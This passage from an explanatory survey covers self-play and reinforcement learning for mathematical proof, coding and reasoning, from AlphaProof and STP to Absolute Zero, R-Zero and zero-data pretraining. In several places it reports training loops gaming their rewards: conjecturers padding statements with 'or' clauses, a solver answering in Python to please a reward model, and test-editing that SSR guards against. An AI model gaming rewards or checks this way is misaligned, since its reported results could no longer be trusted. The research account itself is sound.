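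The evidence therefore supports each side on different tasks. On familiar mathematics, much of the gain comes from more reliably finding solutions the base model could already reach, though a few of these are lost. On less familiar tasks, RL can build procedures that the base model would almost never produce, provided pretraining has supplied the parts and some attempts earn a reward.

Even small extensions could add up, because a model that masters problems at the edge of its ability can then learn from problems that were previously too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend re-testing the model during training to find where that edge has moved. In Go, self-play tracked the edge automatically, but R1-Zero trained on a fixed set of questions, which it went through about 1.6 times.

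## Mathematics: AlphaProof and the proofs of 2026

R1-Zero's main reward was for a correct final answer, so it was also rewarded for faulty arguments that happened to reach the right number. In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so the learner gets feedback as exact as the result of a Go game. But mathematics has no opponent to match the learner's level, so suitable problems have to come from somewhere else. DeepMind's AlphaProof relied mostly on problems written by people, while later provers learned to write some of their own.

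### Lean as a judge

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Suppose we want to prove that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for every x between 0 and 1. Lean shows this inequality as the current goal. One command multiplies out the right-hand side to give 1 + 2x + x², and a second cancels the terms that appear on both sides, which leaves 0 ≤ 2x. A third proves this from the assumption that x is at least 0, and no goals remain. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what the user has assumed or already proved. *Eureka* (2026), a paper about a public proving service, explains that a core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof step by step against the stated theorem.

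A learning system can treat proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is the list of unproved goals, a move is a command, and the system wins when the list is empty.

The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, that found systematic mismatches between the Lean statements and the original problems. Human experts also make many such errors. If a mistranslation makes a hard problem easy, Lean will accept a proof of the easy version.

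### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024). The full paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Training had four stages:

1. **Pretraining.** A language model learned to predict code and mathematics that people had written.
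2. **Fine-tuning.** The model learned to imitate human proofs in Lean, which are scarce. Silver and Sutton put the number at about a hundred thousand.
3. **Translation.** A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) gives the result as 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a search based on AlphaZero's to choose among possible steps. Training then reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted.

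The translations used for training didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and Lean still gives the correct reward for proving or disproving it. At the Olympiad, a faulty translation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated those problems by hand.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It worked on millions of variants of each problem, which might include special cases or weaker versions, until it could prove the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL. It avoids GRPO's difficulty with questions a model always gets wrong, because AlphaProof can learn from variants it occasionally solves.

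The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 was the highest in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. However, the programs took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

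AlphaProof also had help finding answers. Some Olympiad problems ask for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, for example, and the Lean statement has to include the answer before AlphaProof can prove it. According to a passage of the paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a forum thread that a team member started, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates after seeing a few hand-written examples, and it guessed the right answer to every problem that needed one.

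| | From people | From AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Code, mathematical text and about 100,000 Lean proofs | – |
| Training problems | About a million problems in ordinary language | 80 million Lean statements |
| Training proofs | Lean and its library of definitions | About 100 million proofs |
| Contest | Hand-made translations and sample answers | Candidate answers, variants and proofs |

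AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, but it did not learn by self-play as defined earlier, because its task-setter didn't train alongside it. People wrote the original problems for the main training, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed Gemini model wrote the variants for test-time RL. AlphaProof is closer to the first AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero in its use of human data.

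### One model, two roles

A prover eventually stops learning from a fixed set of problems. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports a run in which the model made 2.5 million attempts at theorems it had not yet proved. Only 131 succeeded, about one in 19,000, so further training on the successes had almost no effect.

Their remedy, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), uses the same model as a prover and as a conjecturer, which writes new statements to prove. The model first learns both roles from human proof libraries. To learn conjecturing, it studies pairs of theorems from the same file whose proofs use the same lemma, or supporting result, and it learns to write the second theorem when given the first. Each round of self-play then has four steps:

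1. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the model has already proved, with a lemma from its proof, and writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved theorem in the original collection.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover can prove, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. With 32 attempts, that means between one and eight successes.

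For instance, given the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², the conjecturer proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. This is harder to prove, but the same technique works. The prover proved at least 47 per cent of the conjectures, which gave it far more proofs to learn from than the unproved theorems alone could.

After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5 per cent of the roughly 89,000 statements in a collection called LeanWorkbook. The previous best, 13.2 per cent, came from a system trained only on existing statements. That system used a different model, but Dong and Ma also ran their own model without the conjecturer, and it improved more slowly.

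Many of the statements in LeanWorkbook are false, often because the original problem left out an assumption, so STP's 28.5 per cent is better than it sounds. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP had not proved and judged 13 impossible to prove. They estimated that a perfect prover would score between 38.7 and 68.5 per cent, which would mean STP had proved between two-fifths and three-quarters of the provable statements.

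### Problems that are hard but pointless

A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can write problems that are hard without being useful. One way is to join many claims with "or". To prove "A or B or C or D", a prover only has to find one provable claim, and the others just make it harder to find. STP had some protection against this. It discarded the fifth of conjectures whose proofs were shortest relative to the conjecture's length, and it favored conjectures that resembled the unproved theorems. Some odd ones still got through, such as the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, when the remainder is always 0.

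Bailey and colleagues studied what happens in longer runs. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover and a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, which other researchers had translated from human mathematics. For each target that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related problem. The Solver then makes eight attempts at every problem. The third copy, the Guide, scores the new problems, and the Conjecturer's reward is

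reward = difficulty score × Guide's score

If the Solver succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − *s*, but the score is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. The Guide's score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how relevant the problem is to its target and how cleanly the Conjecturer stated it.

Suppose the Conjecturer writes a clean special case of the target, which the Solver proves in two of eight attempts, and a convoluted statement full of "or" clauses, which it proves in one of eight. Their difficulty scores are 0.75 and 0.875, so the convoluted statement would earn more on difficulty alone. If the Guide scores them 0.9 and 0.2, the rewards become 0.675 and 0.175, and training shifts the Conjecturer toward statements like the special case.

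In a run without the Guide, more than 80 per cent of conjectures came to have "or" in their conclusions, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver had more solvable problems to train on than in the full system but proved slightly fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues projected that the Solver would eventually prove 65.5 per cent of the targets without the Guide and 67.1 per cent with it, and they treat differences of less than 1.1 points with caution.

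Removing the targets did more damage. Without the targets or the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the Solver did no better than with ordinary RL on the targets alone. A Conjecturer that saw the targets but did not learn, as in AlphaProof's test-time RL, was more useful, but still worse than either version that learned from the targets, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

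The Solver's training method mattered too. When the researchers trained it with an RL method that, like GRPO, compares answers within a group, the Solver's proofs lost their variety. It then proved most problems either every time or never, which left the Conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from.

The full system's projected final score was 7 per cent above that of RL alone, and it proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that the RL run never solved. After 200 rounds it had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, about 13,000 in all. The smaller model made 6.3 million attempts and trained on the same problems, so the result shows what long practice on a fixed set can achieve, not that the smaller model was better at mathematics in general.

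The gains from SGS depended on human judgement about which problems are worth solving. The targets came from human mathematics, and the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. The conjecturer and the prover are partners, unlike the players in Go. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most existing theory about self-play concerns adversaries.

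Minimo, a 2024 system, is the closest thing to an AlphaGo Zero of mathematics. It started with random weights, was given only a set of axioms, and learned to make conjectures and prove them. But Dong and Ma note that it worked in a simplified setting with a limited number of possible steps, and it ran for only five rounds.

### General models overtake the specialists

General-purpose language models have since become much better at formal proof than these specialised systems were. In 2025, STP proved eight of 644 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, with 3,200 attempts at each. In November 2026, *Eureka* reported proofs of 670 of 672, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with downloadable weights, without task-specific training. Some of this improvement came from letting the model revise its proofs after reading Lean's feedback, which STP's prover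 could not do. DeepSeek may also have included Lean proofs in the model's training.

*Eureka* also describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop, in which a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones. According to Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, the strongest current systems are typically agents built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

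A proof checker was useful for training but not essential for reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. OpenAI's general model reached that level without one, after general-purpose RL on tasks that are hard to verify, according to *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the model's developers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, which is based on Lean, also reached gold level that year.

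### Three famous problems

In autumn 2026, general models settled three of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, one of them jointly with a mathematician.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture written by one of its models, along with a version in Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

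In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's method extends to a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026). The first Lean proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Independent checks confirmed the proof, but as of 25 November no one had written a complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

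On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere must also match the ordinary sphere in its smooth structure, which is the structure calculus requires. Lean has checked one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the accompanying papers describe infinitely many.

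The Poincaré result drew partly on ideas published by human specialists, who had not found a proof themselves. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that OpenAI's model gave two proofs. The one that Lean has checked uses objects called monopoles. The other follows a research program that Morrison helped develop, and uses mathematical tools that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

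### What the proofs say about a ceiling

These results show that a system whose training begins with human data can pass the human frontier in mathematics. Claude had no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Experts had not neglected these problems, either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written after an earlier batch of OpenAI results in the summer of 2026, Yuen (2026) described seeing the company's model reach a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

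Silver and Sutton reject the claim that imitation alone is enough, and the results don't show that it is. The developers have described training too generally to establish how much prediction and reward each contributed, and the more detailed statements concern earlier results. In May 2026, OpenAI said that a new general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or designed it to search through proof strategies.

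Earlier that year, the OpenAI researcher James Lee described testing a model while it was being trained to reason more rigorously. The model solved two of a set of research problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. This suggests that the training improved the model's ability to solve such problems, but Lee did not say what data or rewards it used. Pachocki links OpenAI's results on open problems to better prediction.

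People had posed all three problems settled in autumn 2026, and decades of human work had shown why the problems mattered. The proofs are therefore evidence that AI can surpass people at answering mathematical questions, but not that it can choose questions as well as people do. In the experiments with SGS, self-play helped only when the Conjecturer was given problems posed by people as targets.

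## Language models that set their own problems: Absolute Zero and its successors

Other researchers have tried to extend self-play to programming, general reasoning and open-ended writing without human-written problems. As in the self-play provers, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and the proposer usually gets the most reward for tasks near the limit of what the solver can do. These loops have improved models, but mostly small ones, and the gains often stop after a few rounds.

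### Absolute Zero: a Python interpreter as judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write small Python programs and answer questions about them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose a program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] gives 14. The three task types are then:

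- Deduction: the solver sees the program and [1, 2, 3], and has to predict 14.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and 14, and has to find an input that gives 14. The answer [3, 2, 1] is also right, because the interpreter only compares the outputs.
- Induction: the solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

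For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.

The proposer doesn't have to solve its own problems, so it can set ones that the model can't yet solve. Suppose a program multiplies two whole numbers and rejects any number below 2. The proposer chooses 47 and 61, the interpreter returns 2,867, and the solver has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model can teach itself because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier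 than solving it.

Like the difficulty score in SGS, the proposer's reward depends on the fraction *s* of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, one that it gets right four times earns 0.5, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. This may seem to favor tasks that are almost impossible, but the solver usually fails all eight attempts at such a task, and the proposer then earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸:

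| Solver's true chance of success | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The average peaks when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. More attempts per task would move the peak towards harder tasks.

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models this way and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size and family, which had been trained by RL on 57,000 human-curated problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Larger coding models gained more, with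 improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Self-play looks weaker in other comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from RL on human-curated mathematics problems. Self-play raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to about 46.8, roughly matching the 46.7 scored by Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model.

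"Zero data" refers only to the training after pretraining. The Qwen and Llama models had already been trained on human text and code, and the results depended on that training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter coding model started behind the general-purpose one in mathematics and finished slightly ahead. The researchers supplied only one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged. A pretrained model can already write enough Python to create its own tasks, and the researchers note that the loop could have started without the example.

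### Planting bugs in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that Absolute Zero might master Python by experimenting with a Python interpreter, but would learn little of what real software contains. Their system, SSR, uses real software repositories, and a single model plants bugs in the code and then repairs them.

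The researchers avoided bug reports in ordinary language because a program can't easily judge whether one is any good. Instead, the model specifies each bug in five files:

1. a patch that inserts the bug
2. a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it
3. a script that runs the tests
4. a program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
5. a list of test files to restore before grading, so that the solver can't succeed by editing the tests

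The solver receives the broken software and the reverse of the second patch, which shows what the tests should require. For example, the model might delete a calendar program's code for leap years, along with a test that 29 February 2028 is a valid date. The solver then receives the deleted test and has to make the program pass it.

Before the solver starts, the system checks that the tests pass on the original software, that enough of them fail after the bug goes in, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. If the bug changes several files, the system restores them one at a time. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the change to that file was part of the bug. The system also deletes the version history so that the solver can't look up the original code.

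The reward for a bug is −1 if it fails these checks and −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it. Otherwise the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts in which the solver repairs the bug, so a bug repaired in one attempt out of eight gives a reward of 0.775. The system can use the result of a failed repair as a new task, because half-finished repairs resemble the mistakes programmers make.

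Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta that had not yet been trained with RL. SSR raised its success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, SSR outperformed a control run that used the same software and settings but trained the model on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. SSR scored higher even though the benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which it had not practised on.

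The control shows that self-made bugs can replace human-written issues, but both runs used software that people had written. People also told the model what kinds of bug to plant. Without detailed guidance, it made trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less. The best results came when people told the model either to remove substantial pieces of code or to undo changes recorded in the project's history, so some of its bugs reversed improvements by human programmers.

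Rewarding the model for the difficulty of its bugs worked only slightly better than rewarding it just for passing the checks. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard. Continuing to produce new bugs did help, since a solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse.

### When no program can check the answer

Without an interpreter, a loop needs some other way to decide which answers to reward. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a majority vote. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *a* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward before a penalty for repetition is

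reward = 1 − 2 × |a − ½|

R-Zero rewards a Challenger model most for writing questions on which five of a Solver model's ten answers agree. The Solver then trains with GRPO on questions where between three and seven agree. After three rounds, four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had gained roughly 2 to 7 points in mathematics.

However, the majority can be wrong. Suppose the answer to a question is 15, but six of the ten attempts make the same mistake and give 12. The Challenger earns 0.8 for the question, and the Solver learns to answer 12. If nine out of ten attempts later give 12, the system discards similar questions as too easy, and nothing in the loop reveals the mistake.

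The questions also get harder as the Challenger improves, so the vote becomes less reliable. Huang and colleagues tracked this in a 4-billion-parameter model, which had started at about 42.6, and compared R-Zero with a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Score, two models | Majority answers correct | Score, one model | Majority answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
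| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Using one model for both roles made the answers less accurate and brought on the decline earlier. Absolute Zero also used one model, but the interpreter supplied the answers. Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. The two-model version was still improving when only about half its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71 per cent were correct.

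In open-ended tasks such as giving advice, there may be no single answer to vote on. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a network that scores the quality of answers. The solver was trained to raise this score and the challenger to lower it. This is a zero-sum game like Go, except that the challenger can win by asking nonsense, which makes the game meaningless. Some runs degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most questions in Python, whether or not that helped.

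The researchers therefore changed both players' rewards to include a score for clear questions and useful answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat its original version in 40.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with about a third for an unchanged model. RL on an existing set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9 per cent.

*SPICE*, a 2025 system, bases its questions on a large collection of documents. Its challenger reads a document and writes a question about it, and its solver has to answer without seeing the document. The document gives the question a factual basis and gives the challenger knowledge that the solver may lack, even though both are the same model. The researchers report gains of 8.9 per cent in mathematics and 9.8 per cent in general reasoning. Because it uses these documents, SPICE depends on human data more openly than Absolute Zero does.

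Two systems from 2026 try to avoid both outside documents and a fixed judge. In G-Zero, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, describe, a proposer writes a question together with a hint. Its reward depends on how much less likely the solver's original answer becomes once the solver sees the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [ln p(token without hint) − ln p(token with hint)]

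If each token of the original answer had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ would be ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. The solver then answers again with the hint and is trained to prefer the new answer to the original. The researchers penalise long hints and repeated questions to stop the proposer from gaming δ.

G-Zero improved results by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and by up to 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. But δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer gets better, so a misleading hint can also produce a large δ. G-Zero's theoretical guarantee weakens as a larger share of the hinted answers are worse.

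*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. A judge that learned from its own scores might only reinforce its biases, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers where the way they were produced predicts which is better. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In others, the solver answers a question in parts and the challenger combines the partial answers. The combined answer should beat the solver's attempt to answer the whole question at once. J-Zero outscored the earlier loops it was compared with by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended tasks.

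These orderings are only tendencies, since combining good partial answers can still produce a bad answer. J-Zero's judge also began as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which other developers had already trained to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

### Why the loops stall

A proposer learns to repeat whatever earned it reward, so its tasks can become more alike over time. In experiments with R-Zero, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the variety of questions stagnates early, at about the same time as the solver's progress. R-Zero's penalty for repetition helps, since removing it lowered mathematics scores by 3.3 points. But the penalty only compares the wording of questions in the same batch, so a proposer can avoid it by changing names and numbers or by returning to questions from an earlier round.

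*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this kind of problem "diversity illusion". To address it, the paper adds a memory to the penalty and measures variety by the skills involved. Open-ended tasks are harder to keep varied. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers tend to generate tidy, familiar tasks rather than unusual ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Without a measure of success, the system also can't identify which tasks are at the right level for the solver.

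Bad tasks can ruin training even when the rewards are accurate. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares seven versions of a training loop in which the solver predicts the output of short programs. When the system stopped checking that the proposed programs ran properly, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward scheme. Checking the tasks therefore mattered more than adjusting the rewards, which fits SSR's finding that rewarding difficulty added little.

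A loop can also run out of things to teach. A program that returns its input unchanged is a valid task, but a solver learns almost nothing from it, and Absolute Zero's proposer tended to produce tasks like this. Liu and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the information in the training data into two parts:

total description length = length of the best model of the data + whatever that model still can't predict

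The first part is structure that a learner can learn and reuse, and the second is noise to that learner. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description and leave nothing unexplained. A million coin tosses also have a very short model, but it predicts none of them. A learner gains little from either, and useful data lie in between. A larger model, or one that can reason for longer, can learn from data that look like noise to a smaller one. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the model's capacity as the loop continues, improving the proposer and judge along with the solver, and bringing in new information from outside.

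Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a warning signal in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts those of the next round. The gain is the model's average loss on the new text minus its average loss on the old text, so losses of 1.5 and 1.2 give a gain of 0.3. A gain near zero means that the new round adds almost nothing to the old one.

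Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a sustained decline began in round 9. Four more common signals, including the variety of the text, gave no clear warning. They recommend stopping once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. They also give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers during training. However, the measure can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

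### How long the loops keep improving

Chu and colleagues found that J-Zero kept improving through at least ten rounds, while the loops they compared it with began to decline after two. They attribute the difference mainly to the judge, which learned alongside the other roles. However, they tested J-Zero on models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ten rounds are too few to tell whether progress would continue through a hundred.

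Larger models have also benefited from self-play. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models with up to 30 billion parameters write whole training environments as code, such as games or tasks with several steps, including the rules and rewards. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward as designer is how much the hint improves its own performance as solver. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts without the hint and seven of eight with it, the designer's reward is 0.625. The reward for an impossible environment is zero, because the hint doesn't help.

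SPADE's 30-billion-parameter model averaged 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best comparison model, which had trained on a fixed set of environments. The designer needed documents from a pretraining corpus and a memory of its earlier environments to work well, so this loop also relied on outside information.

It isn't clear that larger models make self-play last longer. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, and R-Zero's larger models began to decline later. But in *LONGZERO*, a system for reasoning over long documents, Wan and Chen (2026) found that a model with 8 billion parameters gained 1.0 point, compared with 2.7 for a different model with 4 billion. The larger model got 68 per cent of its own questions right every time and 19 per cent wrong every time, which left only 13 per cent to learn from.

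Kuba and colleagues report that, with their added quality score, self-play could continue "effectively, indefinitely". This means that the game no longer broke down, but it doesn't show that the model would keep improving. No public experiment has shown a language model improving indefinitely by setting its own problems. All of these loops also began with models trained on human text, so they can't show whether a model that starts with random weights could learn from problems it sets itself.

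## Pretraining with no human data: an experiment of 2026

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues trained two networks from random weights, one to write programs and the other to predict what those programs print. Neither trained on text, images or any other natural data, yet the second network steadily improved at predicting all of them. The experiment is very small, but it is one of the few tests outside games of what a system can learn from scratch.

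### Predicting the output of any program

The experiment builds on an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The method considers every possible program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and averages their predictions. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for more. Suppose the data are 1, 3, 5, 7. A 20-bit program that keeps adding 2 predicts 9, while a 30-bit program that lists those four numbers and then prints zeros predicts 0. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so if these were the only candidates, the method would give 9 a probability of 99.9 per cent.

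Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if the shortest program that produces the data is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N mistakes and then predicts perfectly. No computer can carry it out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs to approximate it.

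Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, similarly passed random characters through networks with random weights. A model trained on the output could predict real text and code better than chance. Bloem argues that this works because real data come from processes that a computer could simulate, and such data have patterns in common. For instance, a character that is frequent at the start of a string will probably be frequent at the end, though which character it is varies between strings. By this argument, the result is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no predictor beats any other when averaged over all conceivable data.

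### How the two networks train together

Cowsik and colleagues replaced the random choice of programs with a generator that learns which programs to write. The generator writes in a minimal language with eight instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, repeat steps, read a random byte or print. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

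With enough memory and time, this language can express any computation. Any string of instructions will run, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and halts programs that take too long. A generator with random weights can therefore supply training data from the first round, whereas a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward by answering questions.

Each round has four steps:

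1. **Write.** The generator writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered copies of successful ones and some programs from earlier rounds.
2. **Run.** The machine runs each program and records the bytes it prints, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. **Predict.** The learner, which sees only the output, takes one training step on predicting each next byte. This is ordinary pretraining on artificial data.
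4. **Reward.** The generator earns a reward for each program, and RL makes programs like the best ones more likely.

### Why difficulty is the wrong reward

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, as some self-play provers do. But random bytes are the hardest to predict, and the learner can't learn anything from them because its loss can't fall below the 8 bits per byte (log₂ 256) of a blind guess. A generator rewarded for difficulty could therefore fill the training data with noise. The provers gave no reward for problems that the solver always failed, but that rule is hard to apply to sequence prediction, which has no clear pass or fail.

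The reward they chose instead depends on what the learner has recently been learning:

reward = |push on the weights from this program's output · movement of the weights since the halfway point|

In round 1,000, for example, the system looks at how the learner's weights have moved since round 500. It then works out how training on the new output would push those weights, and multiplies the two together, weight by weight. Suppose the learner had only two weights, which had moved by (3, 1):

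| Program's output | Push on the weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 |
| Random bytes | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| A new variation on a pattern it is learning | (2, 1) | 7 |

A pattern the learner has already mastered barely changes its weights. Random bytes do change them, but in a direction unrelated to earlier progress. The reward is high only when the data contains something left to learn that builds on what the learner has been learning. The calculation also scales each weight as the training algorithm does.

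Cowsik and colleagues settled on this formula after trying several at small scale. With learners of one million parameters, the losses in bits per byte were:

| How the system chose programs | Text | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward above | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Reward for the fall in loss after one training step | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
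| Random programs, with no generator | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| The reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

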